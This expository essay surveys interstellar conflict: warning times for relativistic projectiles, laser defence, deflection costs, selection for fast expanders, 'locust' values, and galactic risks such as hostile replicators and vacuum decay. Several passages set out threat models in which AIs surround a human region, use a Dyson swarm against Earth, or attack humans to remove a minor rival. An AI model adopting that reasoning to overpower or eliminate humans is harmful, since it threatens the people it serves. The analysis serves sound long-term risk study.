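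His second weapon is a projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light. At 0.9c, a 1,000-tonne projectile carries almost 200 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year, so it needs no explosives. Unlike a beam, it can also look for its target and steer as it approaches. But the defender may see it coming, and only has to push it slightly off course. Lasers could do this by burning away part of its surface, and they could also blind its sensors.

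According to the critique, deflection would probably take a lot of energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside within the last light hour would take about 10²⁰ joules. But launching that projectile at 0.9c would take at least 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still need about a million times as much energy as the defender. Time is a more serious problem. The critique gives the defender 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover a light hour, but a defender whose telescopes were all at the target would see it at that distance only 400 seconds before impact. Defence therefore depends on distant sensors that survive the first attack. The attacker could make defence harder by cooling its projectiles to hide them, or by sending enough at once to overwhelm the lasers.

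The third weapon is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down before it arrives. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust towards its destination, so the defender would see the exhaust for thousands of years. A magnetic sail needs no fuel, but it also gives off radiation as it brakes. On arrival, the invaders would face an enemy with all its factories nearby, while their own supplies would be millions of years away. Millidge thinks invaders would be useful only late in a war, probably as small replicators that settle in the ruins.

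A cautious defender would scatter its people among billions of habitats on random courses. It would also hide spare factories, keep weapons for retaliation and watch for replicators that got past its defences. Scattering has a drawback for fast digital minds, which would rather stay close together even though that makes them a good target.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually lose more in a war than it could gain. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. He allows exceptions when the attacker hates the defender or the defender is young and unprepared. Otherwise, the first to settle a galaxy probably keeps it.

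### Warning times closer to home

Humans and AIs from Earth would begin as neighbours, and Millidge expects the defence advantage to be smaller at short distances. If a defender sees a projectile leave from a distance *L* at speed *v*, the warning time is

$$t = \frac{L}{v} - \frac{L}{c}$$

The first term is the projectile's travel time, and the second is how long the light from the launch takes to arrive.

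| Launched from | Warning at 0.5c | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| A star 100 light years away | 100 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| Proxima | 4.2 years | 5.6 months | 16 days |
| Neptune's orbit | 4.2 hours | 28 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |

These are the longest possible warnings, because the defender might miss the launch. The last two rows also assume that a launcher capable of these speeds could fit within the Solar System, which would be difficult. An attacker there might instead push an asteroid towards Earth. At 20 kilometres per second, it would take nearly six months to cover 300 million kilometres.

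Lasers benefit even more from short distances. At Proxima, a mirror 8 kilometres wide could keep an infrared beam within the width of the Earth. The attacker's information would be 8.4 years out of date when the beam arrived. In that time, a change in speed of one metre per second would move a habitat about 265,000 kilometres from its predicted position. A laser with a 300-kilometre spot, firing 1,000 times a second, could cover all the possible positions in 13 minutes, so the habitat would have to change speed by much more than one metre per second to be safe.

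Earth cannot dodge an attack. Its orbit is predictable for millions of years, and a defender would have to deflect a projectile by more than 6,000 kilometres to make it miss. Wiblin calls humanity's present position "maximally vulnerable" for this reason, though he thinks an attack by another civilisation in the next 1,000 years is very unlikely. A rival from Earth would know exactly where to aim. If it controlled a Dyson swarm around the Sun, it could focus a millionth of the Sun's output on Earth without warning, making the light there more than 2,000 times as bright as normal sunlight.

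People could make themselves harder to hit by moving into habitats. Housing eight billion people would take 80,000 of the stacked-ring world ships described earlier, which would use less than a millionth of the asteroid belt's mass. Replicators could perhaps build them, but many people would probably refuse to leave Earth. A digital population tied to a Dyson swarm would also be easy to hit, although its members, unlike biological humans, could keep copies elsewhere.

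### Destroying what the attacker wants

Sandberg's *Space races* treats claimed places as secure for a different reason. Its race model assumes that an advanced defender can turn matter into energy and would rather waste its resources than surrender them. An invader would use up resources in a war and gain nothing, so it shouldn't attack unless it wants something other than resources.

This protects humans mainly in the early years. A young AI might want chip factories, power stations and launch sites, and humans could wreck all of these. Later it might want rock and sunlight, which humans could not destroy. The energy in all the world's nuclear weapons is more than ten trillion times too small to blow the Earth apart, and making the planet uninhabitable for people would do little to stop machines from using it.

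The threat would be more believable from digital defenders, because they could store copies of themselves at several stars and burn one system without dying. People on Earth would be threatening to destroy their only home. The threat also fails if the attacker wants to get rid of a rival, since carrying it out would achieve the attacker's goal.

### A slow region surrounded by a fast one

Millidge also assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. According to the critique, this makes the result circular, since equal opponents would naturally find it hard to conquer each other. An AI that had spread around a human region might be much stronger than the humans inside it.

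Suppose humans hold the 25 or so systems within 12.5 light years, and AIs hold the rest of the 17,000 stars within 100 light years. If taking a place requires 100 times the resources needed to hold it, and humans put everything they have into defence, the AIs would need the resources of 2,500 systems to win. They could do this with about 15 per cent of what they had, but they would gain only 25 systems, so attacking would make no sense if they only wanted more resources.

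The same attack would take a smaller share of the AIs' resources as they spread, falling to 0.025 per cent once they held ten million systems. They would still lose resources overall, but they might accept so small a loss to remove even a minor threat, such as the chance that humans would build a rival AI. The fate of the human region would therefore depend increasingly on what the AIs want and less on how strong they are. If humans would accept inspections, the AIs might prefer those to a war.

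Surrounded humans would still have enough energy from the Sun, but they could no longer expand. They would also lose the warning time that distance gives, and an attack could come from any direction.

AI machines might also be inside the human region already. By one estimate, about 100 telescopes could watch a system's asteroid belt for arriving replicators, with one more for each planet, and a single nuclear explosion could destroy each arrival. That estimate assumes ships as visible as the Daedalus starship. A probe carrying a 30-gram replicator would be much harder to spot, and if nobody found it, its descendants could attack from nearby. Watching the outer region of comets would also take far more telescopes than watching the asteroid belt.

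### Does spreading breed conflict?

Some writers think spreading through space would cause wars rather than prevent them. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, politics and religions. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed a powerful government to stop them from fighting out of fear and rivalry. No government could police settlements if its orders took years or centuries to arrive, so Torres expected constant wars. Between wars, Torres wrote, "civilizations wallow in perpetual anxiety" about what their neighbours might do.

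In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney worries more about the Solar System. People who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. He expects colonies on other worlds to grow apart from Earth, which would make such weapons more dangerous.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues that Torres assumes future minds will have the aggression, territorial instincts and loyalty to kin that humans evolved. Minds that can copy themselves and have no genes to pass on may lack all of these. Ćirković accepts that they could still fight over goals or ideologies, but thinks anyone who expects such wars to be common has to show why.

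Ćirković also doubts that interstellar war is practical. Unless one side has far better technology, the defender would have an enormous advantage in supplies and local knowledge. A desperate defender could also destroy everything except the star. Raiders would do better to take one of the billions of undefended stars, and a group that wanted to spread its beliefs could send them by radio. He thinks a large technological gap is very unlikely between groups descended from humans, but a fast-growing AI could create one.

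His argument is stronger against Torres's suggestion that someone might build weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. It would also take tens of millions of years, so the victims would have plenty of time to respond.

Ćirković's best argument is that differences between minds will grow on Earth too. Digital minds could become very unlike humans while still on Earth, where their enemies would be much easier to reach. If differences inevitably caused war, keeping everyone on Earth would not prevent it unless some authority stopped people from becoming different.

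But by Torres's argument, even two peaceful groups could attack each other because neither could trust the other's promises, which is the commitment problem again. Distance makes both trust and attack harder, so the most dangerous neighbours may be at the nearest stars. Even Proxima is too far away for messages to settle a sudden dispute, but a fast projectile from there could arrive only months after anyone saw the launch. Groups in different galaxies would have much less to fear from each other, even though they could hardly negotiate.

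### Selection for fast expanders

Elsewhere in his reply, Ćirković uses natural selection himself. He compares an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible with one that wants to make spaceships. He argues that if they started with equal resources, the spaceship maker would win and fill the universe with its values. This argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that digital minds will leave natural selection behind. Even if digital minds copy themselves without genes, groups that expand faster will eventually hold more places.

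A small difference in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose two groups spread outwards across a flat disc, nobody takes a place from anybody else, and the faster group starts with one narrow wedge of the frontier. As it advances, it also spreads sideways into empty space ahead of the slower group. Each side of its wedge widens by an angle, in radians, of

$$\theta = \sqrt{\left(\frac{v_f}{v_s}\right)^2 - 1}\;\ln\frac{r}{r_0}$$

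where *v*f and *v*s are the front speeds of the faster and slower groups, *r*₀ is the distance of the frontier from the centre at the start, and *r* is its distance later. If the faster group's front moves 2 per cent faster, then between 10 and 50,000 light years its wedge grows by about 196 degrees, which is over half the circle. At 10 per cent faster, it surrounds the slower group before the frontier is 10,000 light years out. Rival strains of bacteria spread across a dish in much the same way.

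Selection needs differences that persist from one generation to the next. Digital minds could check each copy for errors, so a single group might stay nearly identical across the galaxy. But selection could still act between two founding groups with different goals, and settlers might redesign their successors on purpose. *Space races* points out that settling by short hops allows many generations of selection, while sending probes directly to distant galaxies allows few.

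Selection for fast expansion would not necessarily make groups warlike again. In the example above, the faster group gains without attacking anyone, and a group that wasted energy on hopeless attacks would fall behind. Once no empty places were left, selection would favour groups that were good at keeping what they had, as long as defence took fewer resources than attack. Otherwise it would favour conquerors, even if their ancestors had been peaceful.

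#### Values that expand at any cost

In a July 2025 talk, a philosopher asked whether good values could survive this kind of competition. He distinguished two problems. In the first, everyone races to claim galaxies and burns resources that they would all prefer to save. An enforceable agreement would help all of them, so there is some hope of reaching one.

The second problem is a group that values growth for its own sake, which he calls a locust. A paperclip maker would agree to slow down if that left more material for paperclips, but a locust has no later use in mind for the material. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. No agreement could stop it, because it doesn't regard the burning as a waste.

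How much locusts would gain by this depends on physics. A group with better values would lose nothing in the race if it could copy everything locusts do to expand and differ only in how it used what it had claimed. It could mostly do this, because a Dyson swarm produces so much energy that careful settlers could launch fleets of fast ships and still save nearly all of a star's output for later. Burning the rest would add little speed once ships were near the highest useful speed.

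People who insisted on travelling in their own bodies would find it harder to imitate locusts, because they would need heavier ships and would have to protect a population that could not make backups. The philosopher lists the need to protect fragile humans as one possible disadvantage of good values, along with a refusal to lie or cause suffering. Loyal digital agents would avoid these physical limits.

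A later online post argues that careful monitoring could probably protect a settled system from locusts, but that good values would not be enough to stop rivals from claiming empty systems unless one side had an overwhelming lead. This fits the case for a defence advantage, which protects only whoever arrives first.

The philosopher thinks the best futures would probably involve stopping anyone from creating locusts or letting them grow. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or end exploration. He adds that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and compete, and perhaps consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, though nobody knows.

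### Dangers that spread by themselves

A strong defence against conquest may be useless against an enemy or accident that only destroys. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) observes that nuclear weapons could destroy a country in an hour, even if it took thousands of years to build. He expects destruction to still have the advantage over defence at the limits of technology.

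He is most concerned with dangers that could spread across a galaxy. One is a replicator programmed to hunt down civilisations. Another is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone considers hostile replicators certainly possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. He gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible and thinks it would certainly end such a civilisation. These figures are one person's guesses about physics that nobody fully understands.

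Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters, but it also increases the number of groups that could start a galactic one. If each of *n* independent systems has a chance *p* of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the risk for each of 100 billion settled systems is one in a million billion per century, the total risk is about 0.01 per cent per century and 63 per cent over a million years. This problem would arise sooner with fast replicators because they would settle systems more quickly.

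A reply under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a civilisation could defend itself against hostile replicators, and that many of the other dangers depend on doubtful physics. Millidge's analysis supports the first point for a watchful civilisation, but it doesn't cover vacuum decay. A rational conqueror would have no use for vacuum decay as a weapon, since the conqueror would die too. Someone who wanted to end all suffering might still use it, and an experiment might set it off by accident.

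In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone looks for ways to reduce the risk. Settlements could limit how much energy anyone controls, or monitor one another for dangerous experiments. They could also put AIs with the same values in charge of every star system, so that billions of systems would behave almost like one. That would reduce the number of independent chances of disaster, but a serious mistake in the shared values would affect every system.
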